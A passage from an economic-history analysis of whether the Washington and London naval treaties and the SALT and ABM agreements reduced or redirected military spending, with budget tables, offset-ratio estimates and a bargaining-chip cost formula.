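Japan might still have put its savings into cruisers, destroyers and submarines. According to the New Zealand Times' *Within Bounds* (1922), an American naval intelligence survey found that Japan was building or planning more ships of the unrestricted types than any other power, including 15 cruisers and 50 destroyers. The Japanese navy denied evading the treaty and said its revised program of eight cruisers, 24 destroyers and 24 submarines was 13,935 tons smaller than its 1921 plan. These claims could both be true, since the survey compared Japan with its rivals and the navy compared its program with its own earlier plan.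 The earlier plan is the better baseline for an offset ratio, and the comparison with it shows no sign that the treaty pushed extra money into smaller ships in 1922.

O'Neil's figures for actual spending are also evidence against reallocation. Spending on naval equipment fell from 339 million yen in 1921 to 127 million in 1924. Spending on army equipment fell too, from 21 million to 10 million, so the money cut from the navy did not go to army equipment. From 1923 to 1931, spending on naval equipment averaged 163 million yen a year, less than half the 1921 level.

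Japan moved its shipbuilding toward smaller vessels while spending much less on shipbuilding as a whole. By DesRosiers's count, it went from 12 cruisers to 37 between 1922 and 1931, from 58 destroyers to 105, and from 24 submarines to 67, though some of these ships were already under construction when the Washington treaty was signed.

It is harder to say how much Japan would have spent without the treaty. The *Directory and Chronicle* (1921) describes a special naval program of 863 million yen running to 1927, so the government had intended to keep spending. But by O'Neil's estimates the Japanese economy shrank by about 14 percent between 1921 and 1923, and in September 1923 an earthquake wrecked Tokyo and Yokohama. Either could have forced cuts. By 1924, however, the economy had more than recovered and defense spending was still falling. It fell from about 7 percent of national product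 in 1921 to under 4 percent in 1924. The treaty's share of the saving is uncertain, but defense spending would not have fallen this way if Japan had only reallocated it.

### The United States

Most of the fall in American defense spending came too early for the Washington treaty to have caused it. In O'Neil's figures, total spending dropped from $3.3 billion in 1920 to $825 million in 1922 as the country wound down its wartime forces. Fiscal year 1922 ended in June, less than five months after the treaty was signed.

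Between 1922 and 1926 total military spending fell by another $228 million, and naval appropriations fell by almost the same amount. The match is partly luck, since an appropriation is permission to spend, whereas O'Neil measured money spent. Still, it suggests the army did not receive the money cut from the navy.

Some money did move within the class of ships the treaty limited. The treaty stopped the United States from replacing most of its battleships, so the navy wanted to improve the ones it kept. In January 1923 Navy Secretary Edwin Denby asked Congress for $6.5 million to modernize 13 of them and said the job would need another $23.5 million the following year, according to the Otago Witness' *The World's Navies* (1923). He argued that the navy needed the work to keep pace with Britain and Japan. Congress approved the first sum in March so that the ships' guns could tilt higher and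 fire farther. Britain protested that the treaty prohibited this kind of rebuilding, and the navy postponed it. Even the full $30 million would have been small beside the $200 million fall in appropriations in the first two years.

Congress was also slow to buy the cruisers that the treaty allowed. It authorized eight large ones in December 1924, but by the summer of 1927 the navy had started building only two (Braisted 1991, *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*). If Congress had a fixed sum in mind for defense, the money should have gone to cruisers or the army, but it went to neither.

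The treaty's savings are harder to measure because Congress would not pay for all the cruisers the treaty permitted, and might not have paid for the battleships it banned either. The General Board, a panel of senior officers that advised the navy, had proposed a million tons of capital ships each for the United States and Britain, nearly twice what the treaty allowed. Compared with that proposal, the treaty saved an enormous sum, but Congress had never agreed to a fleet that size.

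The ships already under construction are better evidence of a real saving. According to a chapter in Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), the United States was building seven battleships and six battlecruisers at the time. Most of them never entered service as capital ships. Congress could have abandoned the half-built ships without a treaty, but Japan would have gone on building.

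### Britain

The British navy was already shrinking when the Washington conference opened. In 1919 the government had told the armed services to assume in their planning that no great war would come within ten years, an instruction later known as the Ten Year Rule. Naval spending fell from £92.5 million in 1920 to £76.0 million in 1921. The navy had cut its capital ships in full commission to 20 in 1920 and then to 16.

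Scrapping ships under the Washington treaty saved Britain little. DesRosiers found that of the 24 capital ships on the British scrapping list, the navy had already marked 16 for disposal and four existed only as designs. Cancelling those four saved more. They were very large battlecruisers, known as super-Hoods, which the government had announced in 1921 as the start of a long-delayed replacement program.

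Four days after the Washington treaty was signed, a government committee under Sir Eric Geddes, a former navy minister, published its first proposals for cutting public spending. It proposed cutting £21 million from the navy's estimates, on top of the savings expected from the treaty and the end of wartime costs. The Admiralty, which ran the navy, disputed the details and fought the plan in Cabinet. DesRosiers thinks the report still did lasting damage, because it made economy the test of every naval request, and ministers used the Ten Year Rule in the same way.

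British naval spending fell by £17.5 million between 1921 and 1922. In 1923 Leopold Amery, by then navy minister, estimated that the Washington treaty saved £15 million to £20 million a year. Although the two figures are similar, the treaty did not cause the whole fall, because the end of wartime costs and the Geddes campaign also reduced spending in 1922. Amery's figure is probably an estimate of what Britain avoided spending by not building the super-Hoods, and it is correct only if Parliament would have paid for them. Parliament might not have, because the postwar boom had ended in the winter of 1920–21 and many members were reluctant to pay even for a fleet equal to the next largest.

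Total British defense spending stayed between about £107 million and £120 million from 1923 to 1931, which looks more like a fixed budget than the Japanese or American figures do. Within that total, air force spending rose from £10.5 million to £17.9 million, while army spending fell from £46.2 million to £38.6 million.

The navy also shifted money toward construction, which rose from about a quarter of naval spending in 1922–23 (roughly £14 million) to more than a third in 1927–28 (roughly £20 million). The money paid for the two new battleships that the treaty allowed Britain, completed in 1927, and for a series of 10,000-ton cruisers.

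On Amery's estimate that the treaty saved £15 million to £20 million, these figures put a rough ceiling of 0.6 to 0.8 on Britain's offset ratio. Construction and the air force each cost about £6 million more in 1927 than in 1922, so the treaty added about £12 million if it caused the whole increase. The true ratio is probably lower, because the construction figure includes two battleships, a class the treaty limited, and Britain had other reasons to build up its air force. But if Parliament would have refused most of the money for the super-Hoods, the treaty prevented less spending than Amery estimated, and the ratio could exceed 1.

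### Cruisers and the Geneva conference of 1927

With battleships limited, the 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns became the most powerful surface warship a navy could build in any number. Sailors called it the "treaty cruiser," and designers everywhere aimed for the treaty's maximum size. By 1927, according to Braisted, the British Empire was building 13 and Japan had eight under construction or planned.

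In the summer of 1927, the Coolidge administration invited Britain and Japan to Geneva to extend the Washington treaty's limits to smaller ships. The American delegation proposed 250,000 to 300,000 tons of cruisers each for the United States and Britain, and 150,000 to 180,000 for Japan. The British wanted 70 to 75 cruisers to patrol their long trade routes. Admiral Hilary Jones, the senior American naval delegate, calculated that these would total 600,000 tons. The British also wanted to limit the number of large cruisers, partly because they cost much more. The Americans preferred large cruisers because they had few overseas bases and needed ships that could sail far without refueling. They eventually offered a ceiling of 400,000 tons, but the delegates could not agree on how much of it should go to large cruisers, and the conference broke up on August 4.

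Congress responded with a larger cruiser program. By February 1929 the United States had 33 cruisers built, under construction or authorized, 23 of them with 8-inch guns. The 33 ships totaled just over 300,000 tons, roughly the ceiling that the American delegation had proposed at Geneva. If Britain had accepted that ceiling, the United States could have built the same ships, so an agreement on American terms would have saved the United States little money, and any savings would have come from British spending.

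The cruiser competition alarmed admirals more than it affected budgets. British naval spending stayed between £54 million and £60 million from 1923 to 1929, and Japanese spending on naval equipment hardly changed between 1926 and 1929. American naval appropriations rose from $312 million in 1926 to $385 million in 1929 but remained well below their 1922 level.

### The London treaty and its "defects"

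Jones helped to get around the deadlock in 1929 by suggesting a formula, soon called the yardstick, that would convert cruisers with 6-inch guns into an equivalent tonnage of larger ones. Britain and the United States could then count their navies as equal even though they had built different fleets. At London in April 1930, Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to limit their cruisers, destroyers and submarines, which closed most of the gap that the Washington treaty had left.

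British naval spending then fell about 10 percent, from £56.0 million in 1929 to £50.2 million in 1932. Army spending, which no treaty limited, fell about 12 percent over the same years. The Great Depression is therefore a better explanation than the treaty for most of the naval cut.

In Japan, the London treaty created a new demand for naval funding. It limited Japan to 60 percent of the American tonnage in large cruisers, but allowed it about 70 percent in cruisers, destroyers and submarines combined, according to the National Diet Library of Japan's *London Naval Conference*. The chief of the naval staff, Admiral Katō Kanji, tried to persuade the emperor to block the treaty. To win the navy's acceptance, the cabinet promised it extra money for other needs if the economy permitted.

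The Japanese navy asked for 500 million yen to make up for what it called the treaty's defects. According to *Katō's final years*, the government tried to cut about 125 million from this request, and the navy refused to go below 378 million. The vice-minister of the navy complained that with so little money it could "move neither hand nor foot." The two sides compromised only after their quarrel became public. By O'Neil's figures, Japan spent 561 million yen on all its armed forces in 1930 and 118 million on naval equipment. Even the navy's minimum was more than three times that year's spending on naval equipment.

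This resembles Melvin Laird's demand for new weapons in return for supporting the SALT agreements in 1972. For Japan, the London treaty may well have had an offset ratio above 1, since it set limits close to what the navy already had and gave the admirals a claim on hundreds of millions of yen. But it is hard to tell how much of the later spending resulted from the treaty. Spending on naval equipment rose only from 151 million constant yen in 1930 to 160 million in 1931, then jumped to 215 million in 1932. By then the army had begun its conquest of Manchuria, and a new finance minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, was borrowing and spending to pull Japan out of the Depression. Both would have favored a larger navy even without the treaty.

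### Did the treaties save money or move the race?

Scholars have argued both that the treaties restrained naval competition and that they redirected it. According to the foreword to Goldstein and Maurer, Harold and Margaret Sprout credited the Washington treaty with preventing a new arms race in the first serious history of the conference, published in 1940. In the 1970s the political scientist Hedley Bull pointed out that limits on big-gun ships had encouraged navies to work on alternatives, particularly aircraft carriers and submarines, and warned that SALT might do the same for weapons other than long-range missiles. Hall's *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation, 1927-1936* (1982) concludes that the treaties did not stop naval rivalry but let Britain give up its naval supremacy to the United States with little friction.

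DesRosiers's fleet counts allow a rough check on Bull's argument. The table combines the navies of Britain, the United States and Japan.

| Type of ship | 1922 | 1931 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 79 | 46 |
| Aircraft carriers | 6 | 16 |
| Cruisers | 72 | 109 |
| Destroyers | 559 | 546 |
| Submarines | 221 | 233 |

Bull's argument holds for carriers, whose number almost tripled. It also fits cruisers, though he did not stress them. It fits submarines only in Japan, where the number nearly tripled, while Britain's fell from 93 to 59. The counts do not reflect size or quality, and a new 10,000-ton cruiser cost far more than the old ships it replaced. Navies would also have built more carriers in the 1920s even without a treaty, because aircraft were improving quickly.

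This is consistent with the Sprouts' argument, because a naval race can move into new kinds of ship and still cost less. Japan had both the most visible shift toward smaller ships and the largest proven fall in spending on ships. The Sprouts' case is weaker for Britain and the United States, where it depends on whether legislatures that were already cutting spending would have paid to finish the battleships.

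A common complaint against the treaties also implies that they held down spending. The introduction to Goldstein and Maurer argues that the limits kept Britain and the United States from rearming quickly enough in the 1930s. If the treaties had only moved money from battleships to equally useful weapons, the two countries would not have fallen so far behind.

### When the limits lapsed

The Washington treaty expired on December 31, 1936. Japan had given notice in December 1934 that it would leave, and its delegates walked out of a second London conference in January 1936. That March, Britain, the United States and France signed a weaker treaty that limited the size and guns of each ship but not the number a country could build.

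The table continues the earlier one, in the same units.

| Year | Britain: navy | Britain: army | Britain: air | Japan: naval equipment | Japan: army equipment | Japan: all defense | US: all defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 51.0 | 38.6 | 17.9 | 160 | 39 | 646 | 861 |
| 1932 | 50.2 | 36.1 | 17.1 | 215 | 82 | 854 | 872 |
| 1933 | 53.4 | 37.5 | 16.7 | 237 | 81 | 1,004 | 841 |
| 1934 | 56.6 | 39.7 | 17.7 | 275 | 67 | 1,065 | 729 |
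| 1935 | 64.9 | 44.7 | 27.5 | 330 | 78 | 1,142 | 913 |
| 1936 | 81.0 | 55.0 | 50.0 | 312 | 96 | 1,171 | 1,127 |
| 1937 | – | – | – | 353 | 662 | 1,958 | 1,122 |
| 1938 | – | – | – | 490 | 1,445 | 2,854 | 1,177 |

Japanese spending on naval equipment doubled between 1931 and 1935, while the treaties were still in force. In late 1935, after an all-night negotiation with Takahashi, the army and navy won Japan's largest peacetime military budget up to that time, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Japanese Budget* (1935). Takahashi had been the main obstacle to higher military spending, and rebel army officers murdered him three months later.

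Between 1933 and 1936, British spending on the air force, which no naval treaty had limited, tripled, while spending on the navy rose by about half and on the army by slightly less. If the end of naval limits had driven rearmament, spending on the navy should have risen fastest. Hall describes Britain as facing threats from both Germany and Japan by the mid-1930s, and fear of German bombers explains the air force's share much better than the end of naval limits does.

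In the United States the ceilings may even have served as targets. In 1934 Congress authorized the navy to build up to the treaty limits, which it had neglected to do for more than a decade. Total defense spending rose by more than half between 1934 and 1936, stayed flat in 1937, the first year without the limits, and rose only 5 percent in 1938. The large increase came in 1940, after war broke out in Europe.

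There are two reasons to think the treaties' lapse had some effect on spending. Governments knew from the end of 1934 that the limits would probably end, so they could prepare before 1936. Warships also take years to build, so the cost of new battleships would appear mainly after 1937. Japan began one battleship in 1937 and a sister ship in 1938, each almost twice the size the treaty had allowed. Its spending on naval equipment rose from 312 million yen in 1936 to 490 million in 1938 and 879 million in 1940.

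Even so, naval equipment accounted for only about 11 percent of the rise in Japanese defense spending between 1936 and 1938. About 80 percent went to army equipment for the war in China, which began in July 1937.

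## Did the SALT agreements hold down spending on nuclear forces?

Unlike the 1922 Washington treaty, which stopped work on battleships already under construction, the 1972 freeze on long-range missile launchers halted no comparable work in the United States. Hunt (2015), in *Melvin Laird and the Foundation of the Post-Vietnam Military*, an official history of Nixon's first defense secretary, notes that the country had stopped adding land-based missiles before the SALT negotiations opened in November 1969. Any American savings from the agreements therefore had to come from limiting missile defenses, which the United States was building, or from avoiding a future arms race with the Soviet Union that might never have happened.

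### What the agreements limited

The Interim Agreement of 1972 froze launchers, meaning silos on land and missile tubes in submarines. The Congressional Budget Office's *Modernizing U.S. Strategic Offensive Forces* (1983) lists the limits. The United States could keep 1,054 land-based launchers and 656 submarine tubes, or 710 tubes if it dismantled its old Titan II silos. The Soviet Union could keep 1,618 land-based launchers and 740 tubes, and could add up to 210 more tubes by giving up older land-based launchers. The United States accepted the higher Soviet ceilings because American missiles carried more warheads and had better guidance.

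The ABM Treaty allowed each side two sites with no more than 100 interceptors each, which ruled out a defense of the whole country. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site each, and the United States chose Grand Forks, North Dakota, while the Soviet Union chose Moscow.

Neither agreement limited bombers, cruise missiles or the accuracy of warheads. The largest gap turned out to be that neither limited how many warheads a missile could carry. By 1972 American engineers could put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target, a technology called MIRV. A silo that had held a missile with one warhead could now hold a Minuteman III with three, and later an MX, a much larger missile, with ten.

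President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. It set four ceilings, each inside the one before it:

| What counted | Ceiling for each side |
|---|---|
| All long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,250 |
| Launchers of multiple-warhead missiles, plus bombers carrying long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 |
| Launchers of multiple-warhead missiles | 1,200 |
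| Launchers of multiple-warhead missiles based on land | 820 |

SALT II also set loose limits on warheads per launcher. A new land-based missile could carry up to 10 warheads, a submarine missile up to 14, and a B-52 bomber up to 20 cruise missiles. Each side could introduce only one new type of land-based missile.

Carter asked the Senate to set the SALT II treaty aside in early 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and it never came to a vote. Both governments still kept roughly to the launcher ceilings until June 1986, when President Ronald Reagan announced that the United States would stop. Soviet forces never came down to the limit of 2,250 launchers, so the overall ceiling worked as a freeze for Moscow. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *Forgoing SALT* (1986), the Soviet Union stayed within about 2,504 launchers, roughly what it had when the negotiations ended.

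Both arsenals kept growing under the SALT limits. Between 1982 and 1986 each side added about 2,000 warheads, and the office expected the American total to rise from 10,500 to about 13,700 by 1996 even if the launcher ceilings stayed in force.

### American and Soviet spending

American strategic forces shrank most before there was any agreement. The Congressional Budget Office's *Resources for Defense*, published in January 1981, lists 1,160 strategic bombers in 1964 and 469 in 1970. Over the same period, the number of aircraft defending the country against Soviet bombers fell from 1,429 to 583. Missiles were replacing bombers, and a missile in a silo needs far fewer people than an aircraft. The figures are for aircraft rather than spending, but cutting two such expensive fleets by about 60 percent must have lowered the cost of running them well before the first SALT agreement in 1972.

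The U.S. strategic force changed much less after 1970. It had 656 submarine missiles in 1970, 1975 and 1980, and about 1,054 land-based missiles throughout. The number of bombers fell by another 93 over the decade, to 376.

Total defense spending followed the Vietnam War more closely than it followed SALT. Adjusted for inflation, it peaked during the war, fell sharply until 1975 and then rose slowly to about its early-1960s level in 1981. As a share of national output, it dropped from between 8 and 10 percent to about 5 percent. SALT cannot explain the largest cuts, which fell on forces that no agreement limited. Between 1970 and 1975, the navy lost a third of its ships and the services lost 31 percent of their tactical fighters.

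The SALT talks may have held back some strategic spending while they lasted. Alexander Haig, Kissinger's deputy, told Nixon in a taped conversation that they could not put certain strategic forces into that year's budget "while the SALT is on," according to a State Department transcript. Delaying those forces would have saved money only if the government never bought them.

In the early 1980s strategic spending rose steeply while both sides were still observing the launcher ceilings. The table shows the Congressional Budget Office's January 1981 projections, based on programs Congress had already approved. Amounts are budget authority in billions of 1982 dollars.

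| Fiscal year | Strategic forces | All defense | Strategic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 15.6 | 190.0 | 8% |
| 1982 | 18.1 | 196.1 | 9% |
| 1983 | 24.9 | 202.1 | 12% |
| 1984 | 29.1 | 206.5 | 14% |
| 1985 | 30.9 | 206.8 | 15% |

The actual rise in strategic spending was probably smaller. The office's 1986 study implies that the Pentagon then put its strategic spending at about $25 billion a year in 1987 dollars, or roughly $21 billion in 1982 dollars, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same spending. Strategic spending still grew by about a third in five years under the SALT ceilings.

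Soviet spending is much harder to measure, because the published Soviet defense budget left out most of the cost. The CIA instead estimated how many weapons and troops the Soviet Union had and what each cost. In 1976 it roughly doubled its estimate of the military's share of Soviet output, from 6 to 8 percent to 11 to 13 percent, mainly because its analysts now thought Soviet arms factories were less efficient than they had assumed. *The Cost Argument and SALT II*, an article opposing the treaty on the website of the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly, cites a CIA figure of 11 to 12 percent but adds that other estimates, including one from the Pentagon's intelligence agency, were 14 to 17 percent or higher. In 1983 the CIA revised its view again and said it thought Soviet military spending had grown by only about 2 percent a year since 1976, and spending on new weapons hardly at all.

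If the CIA's 1983 revision was right, Soviet weapons purchases leveled off four years after the first SALT agreements. The agreements could have contributed to that, but so could a slowing economy. The CIA had changed its estimate of the whole Soviet military effort by a factor of two, so its figures are too rough to show whether SALT saved a few percent.

Opponents of the treaties thought they had not reduced Soviet spending. The Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* (1979) argued that Moscow had used the 1972 agreements to legitimize a buildup it had already begun. If so, the buildup belongs in the baseline of what Moscow would have spent without a treaty, and the agreements would have neither saved the Soviet Union money nor caused the extra spending.

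### A missile defense that Congress might never have funded

The ABM Treaty is the most likely source of a real saving, because it stopped a program that was under way. The Nixon administration planned 12 sites for its missile defense, Safeguard. In January 1970, according to Hunt, Deputy Defense Secretary David Packard estimated missile-defense spending under the full plan at $11.7 billion for fiscal years 1971 to 1974 and thought all 12 sites could be ready by October 1977. That is almost $3 billion a year, or about 4 percent of the $72.5 billion the Pentagon expected to spend in 1971. The Pentagon still kept the 12-site option open in its plan for fiscal 1973.

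Congress resisted the missile-defense program. In April 1971 the White House counted 51 senators ready to vote against that year's program, and Congress withdrew the authorization it had given a year earlier for a third site, in Missouri. Kissinger's staff conceded in the *Special SALT BriefNotes* of May 1972 that they could not get the full system through Congress "under any circumstances." Even a four-site version tended to win votes only as a bargaining chip.

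When Nixon signed the treaty, builders were at work on two sites, in North Dakota and Montana. The treaty permitted only one site near missile silos, so the Montana site had to be abandoned. If Congress would have funded only those two, the treaty saved the cost of one site. Dividing Packard's $11.7 billion by 12 gives about $1 billion a site, or roughly $2.2 billion in 1982 prices. This crude average omits what the sites would have cost after 1974 and spreads the cost of development evenly over sites that Congress might never have approved.

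Congress might have funded more of Safeguard if the talks had failed. Senators who opposed the system were voting while negotiators were offering to limit it, and a collapse of the talks, followed by more Soviet missiles, could have changed some votes. The full 12-site system is therefore a conceivable baseline, but a much less likely one than two to four sites.

By restricting Soviet defenses, the treaty could also have saved the United States money on offense, since fewer warheads would be enough to get through. The United States did not make that saving, and Hunt's account of the talks suggests that this was because American officials valued multiple warheads for other reasons too. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the negotiator Paul Nitze wanted them to reach more than 500 additional Soviet targets. Packard wanted them to offset the Soviet lead in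 the number of missiles.

The ABM Treaty's ban on larger missile defenses may have made it more expensive to protect land-based missiles. In 1981 the Congressional Budget Office considered using interceptors to guard only the shelters that held missiles, and thought this might be cheaper than building thousands more shelters. The office had not estimated the system's cost and listed several technical doubts. Any workable version would almost certainly have required the United States to abandon the treaty.

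### What it would have cost to match a larger Soviet force

SALT II's direct effect on American spending was tiny. In 1983 the Congressional Budget Office compared the Reagan administration's plans with the same plans kept within the SALT ceilings. To comply, the United States would have to retire some Poseidon submarines and about 350 Minuteman III missiles early. It could still buy every new weapon it wanted, so investment costs would hardly change. Operating costs would fall by about $5.7 billion from 1984 to 2000, in 1984 dollars. This was less than 1 percent of the expected cost of strategic forces, which was about $50 billion a year including their share of support costs. The office also thought that dismantling the old weapons by the agreed procedures would probably use up the saving.

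Opponents of SALT II also argued that strategic forces took too small a share of the defense budget for any limit on them to save much. The share was about 8 percent in 1981 but was planned to reach 15 percent by 1985, so this argument grew weaker as the buildup went on. The SALT ceilings saved little mainly because they applied to old weapons that were cheap to keep. A deep cut in new weapons could have saved far more.

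Supporters of the treaty expected it to save money by reducing what the United States had to build in response to Moscow. The Federation of American Scientists (1984), which wanted the limits to continue after 1985, wrote that they would spare the country the cost of "keeping up with the nuclear Joneses." Two sets of official estimates give figures for this possible saving.

The first came from studies that the Congressional Budget Office made in 1979, among them *SALT II and the costs of modernizing U.S. strategic forces* (1979), and updated in its January 1981 report. They concerned the MX missile. The Air Force planned to move 200 of them secretly among 4,600 concrete shelters in Utah and Nevada. Soviet planners would not know which shelters held missiles, so they would have to attack nearly all of them. Every additional Soviet warhead could destroy one more shelter, and the United States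 would need about one more shelter to make up for it. The office calculated how many shelters and missiles the United States would need for 1,000 of its warheads to survive an attack:

| Soviet land-based force | Soviet warheads | Shelters | MX missiles | Investment (billions of 1982 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within SALT II limits | 5,928 | 5,828 | 275 | 47 |
| More multiple-warhead missiles | 9,100 | 9,159 | 350 | 60 |
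| More warheads on each missile | 15,000 | 15,120 | 400 | 78 |
| Both | 23,000 | 23,485 | 450 | 106 |

On these figures, SALT II was worth between $13 billion and $59 billion to the United States, or about $3.5 million to $4 million for each Soviet warhead it prevented. The Soviet Union was making about 125 multiple-warhead missiles a year. At that rate it could have filled all of its roughly 1,400 silos with them by 1987, two years before the Air Force expected to finish the shelters.

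The saving depended on the United States building the MX shelters, which it never did. By 1983 the plan was to put 100 MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos, where they would be vulnerable regardless of how many warheads the Soviet Union had. Nobody was proposing to build another shelter for each additional Soviet warhead, so limiting warheads no longer avoided that cost.

The second estimate dates from 1986, when Reagan abandoned the ceilings. The CIA had told Congress the year before that without limits the Soviet Union could have between 16,000 and 21,000 warheads by the mid-1990s. The Congressional Budget Office took the highest figure and estimated what the United States would need to match it. Its options included 867 more MX missiles in Minuteman silos, 36 more Trident missile submarines, or 270 more bombers carrying 28 weapons each. The MX missiles would cost about $27 billion to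 buy, in 1987 dollars. The submarines would cost about $94 billion, plus three or four new bases at roughly $2 billion each and $2.5 billion a year to operate the fleet. With one shipyard building one Trident a year, the country could not have finished 36 by the mid-1990s.

These numbers must be corrected before they count as savings from SALT, because the office expected the Soviet Union to have about 1,600 more warheads than the United States in 1996 even if the limits continued. It expected a gap of about 6,900 without them, so only 5,300 of those warheads would have been due to the end of the limits. If the United States had been willing to accept the smaller gap, the avoided cost would fall by about a quarter, to between $21 billion and $72 billion.

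Richard Perle, the Pentagon official responsible for arms control policy, defended the decision to drop SALT by telling Congress that it would not fundamentally change the size of either side's forces. The CIA, which had less stake in the decision, also thought that the Soviet Union would not necessarily go beyond 12,000 to 13,000 warheads without limits. The Congressional Budget Office projected about 15,300 warheads for a Soviet force *within* the limits. The two agencies may have counted warheads differently, but by the CIA's lower figure, the limits were not holding down the size of the Soviet force.

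The United States could also have responded more cheaply by keeping old Poseidon submarines in service and fitting more B-52s with cruise missiles. This would have added about 2,000 warheads by 1990 for some $1.1 billion, giving it 13,600 warheads compared with 14,300 in an expanded Soviet force. Or it could have done nothing, since thousands of American warheads would have survived a Soviet attack in either case.

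### Multiple warheads, Trident and cruise missiles

The strongest evidence that SALT redirected the arms race is the growth in warheads. The Department of Defense's official history *SALT II* concludes that because the agreements allowed multiple warheads and modernization, they "in fact exacerbated" the competition. This is a fair description of the arsenals, but it applies to budgets only if the agreements caused the spending on multiple warheads, and in the United States the spending mostly came first.

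American multiple-warhead missiles were in development before the talks began. Hunt describes officials reasoning in 1969 that with several warheads on each Minuteman and on the new Poseidon submarine missile, the United States could accept a freeze on the number of launchers. Wheeler thought that even a pause in testing multiple warheads would end the Poseidon program. The Joint Chiefs rejected a negotiating option that would have banned them, and in August 1971 Nixon called halting them "worse than stopping ABM." So the United States agreed to cap launchers partly because it had found a better way to add warheads. This fits Huntington's view that states agree most easily to limit the weapons that matter least. Most of the American spending on multiple warheads would therefore have happened without a treaty.

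The Soviet case is less clear. In the ten years or so to 1983, the Soviet Union more than quadrupled its strategic warheads while it could not freely add launchers. A launcher freeze makes each launcher more valuable, which gives a country reason to put more warheads on it. But Soviet engineers were already testing a missile with three warheads in 1970, before the freeze, and Moscow also had good reason to copy an American advantage.

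The Trident submarine was more closely tied to the agreements. In October 1971 Laird urged Kissinger to put substantial money for new missile submarines into the 1973 budget, in response to the growth in Soviet offensive weapons. Kissinger saw that the choice of submarine would determine what the United States should seek at the talks. If it built more Poseidon submarines quickly, it would want submarine missiles left out of the agreement so that it could catch up with the Soviet fleet. If it waited for Trident, which would not be ready before 1978, it would want them included to keep the Soviet fleet from growing in the meantime. The administration chose Trident and then got a freeze that covered submarines. In its briefing notes of May 1972, it assured readers that the agreement did not affect the program, then known as ULMS.

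Like Laird, the Joint Chiefs set a condition for supporting SALT. They wanted research and development of new strategic offensive weapons to continue, according to the Department of Defense history.

The administration also amended its request for the 1973 military budget because of the agreements, and the Senate examined the amended request from June 6 to July 26, 1972, in hearings that the U.S. Congress published that year. The amended request is the best place to look for spending that SALT itself caused. But Trident was already in the budget before Nixon went to Moscow, so the agreements could at most have sped it up or protected it from cuts.

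SALT II's counting rules favored some weapons over others. A B-52 with 20 cruise missiles counted as one launcher under the ceilings, the same as a missile with a single warhead. The Reagan administration planned to deploy about 3,200 air-launched cruise missiles by the early 1990s, first on B-52s and then also on the new B-1B. Cruise missiles were also a cheap way to keep old bombers useful against better Soviet air defenses, so the Air Force would have wanted many of them even without the treaty.

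The treaty's limit on missile size also became a design target, as the 10,000-ton limit on cruisers had in the 1920s. One plan in a Pentagon paper of April 1979, *ICBM and Strategic Force Modernization Options*, called for 200 new land-based missiles of the largest size SALT II allowed. The paper shows that planners were treating the limit as a specification, but not whether the Air Force would have chosen a larger or smaller missile without the treaty.

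The SALT years only partly support Huntington's claim that a race to improve weapons rather than add more of them does not normally raise military budgets. Under the ceilings, the number of American warheads able to destroy hardened targets such as missile silos was due to triple from 3,300 in 1986 to 10,100 in 1996, while the number of launchers hardly grew. But strategic spending rose in the early 1980s because the United States was replacing its submarines, bombers and land-based missiles at the same time, and because Congress had come to agree that defense spending should increase.

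### Estimating the offset ratio

Almost all the spending that the 1972 agreements prevented was on missile defense. The launcher freeze prevented almost no American spending, because the number of American missiles had already stopped growing.

The spending that the agreements caused can only be illustrated. Suppose that they led the United States to buy one Trident submarine that it would not otherwise have bought. With its missiles, a submarine cost about $2.2 billion in 1982 prices. Hedge spending comes on top. In fiscal 1981 Congress approved $282 million for research on missile defense, partly to keep open an option that the treaty had closed. At that rate a decade of research would cost about $3.1 billion in 1982 prices, and half of it, $1.6 billion, might be due to the treaty. The caused spending is then $3.8 billion, and the ratio depends on how many Safeguard sites Congress would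 have funded if there had been no treaty to leave it with one:

| Sites without a treaty | Spending prevented (billions of 1982 dollars) | Spending caused | Offset ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 24.2 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 1.7 |

The votes in Congress point to the lower rows, where the result depends heavily on Trident. The two-site ratio drops to 0.7 if the agreements caused no extra submarine and rises to 2.7 if they caused two. A plausible range for the 1972 agreements is therefore from about 0.6 to well above 1. The estimate is weak because it depends on a few billion dollars, and the United States was spending far more than that on defense every month.

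For SALT II, the ratio was about 1 if the Soviet Union would have built the same force without the treaty, because dismantling costs would have used up the small operating savings. The ratio falls to between 0.1 and 0.2 if the Soviet Union would have built up to 21,000 warheads and the United States would have matched it, but neither government had decided to do so by 1986.

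## Were weapons built as bargaining chips traded away?

The United States began building Safeguard two years before it signed the ABM Treaty, partly so that its negotiators would have something to give up. The money spent on Safeguard has to be subtracted from whatever the treaty saved. The same is true of other American weapons of the 1970s and 1980s that officials defended as bargaining chips or that critics hoped to see traded.

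### How a chip adds to spending

To create a bargaining chip, a government asks the legislature to fund a weapon that it might not buy on military merits, arguing that the rival will concede more if it faces the prospect of that weapon. If the legislature agrees, development begins and the program gains the support of the service that will operate the weapon, the firms that build it, and the planners and allies who find new uses for it. When a deal is close, the government can trade the weapon, keep it, or cancel it for reasons unrelated to the talks.

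In all three cases, spending rises before an agreement. It can stay higher afterwards if the weapon's supporters are strong enough to keep the weapon, or if the government wants to hold it as a bargaining chip for another round of talks.

Whether a trade saves money depends on what the government would have done without the talks. Suppose a weapon would cost F in full, the state spends S on it before giving it up, and q is the chance that the state would have built it anyway. Without talks, the state would have spent qF on average. With talks it spends S, so the trade saves money only if

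$$q > \frac{S}{F}$$

If the weapon costs 40 and the state has spent 10 before making a deal, q has to be above 0.25 for the trade to save money. For a weapon built purely as a chip, q is zero, so trading it away cannot save anything. It only ends spending that the talks caused. If the state keeps a weapon instead of trading it away, the talks add (1 − q)F to its spending on average. The formula leaves out the rival's concessions, which may spare the state other costs.

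### Safeguard

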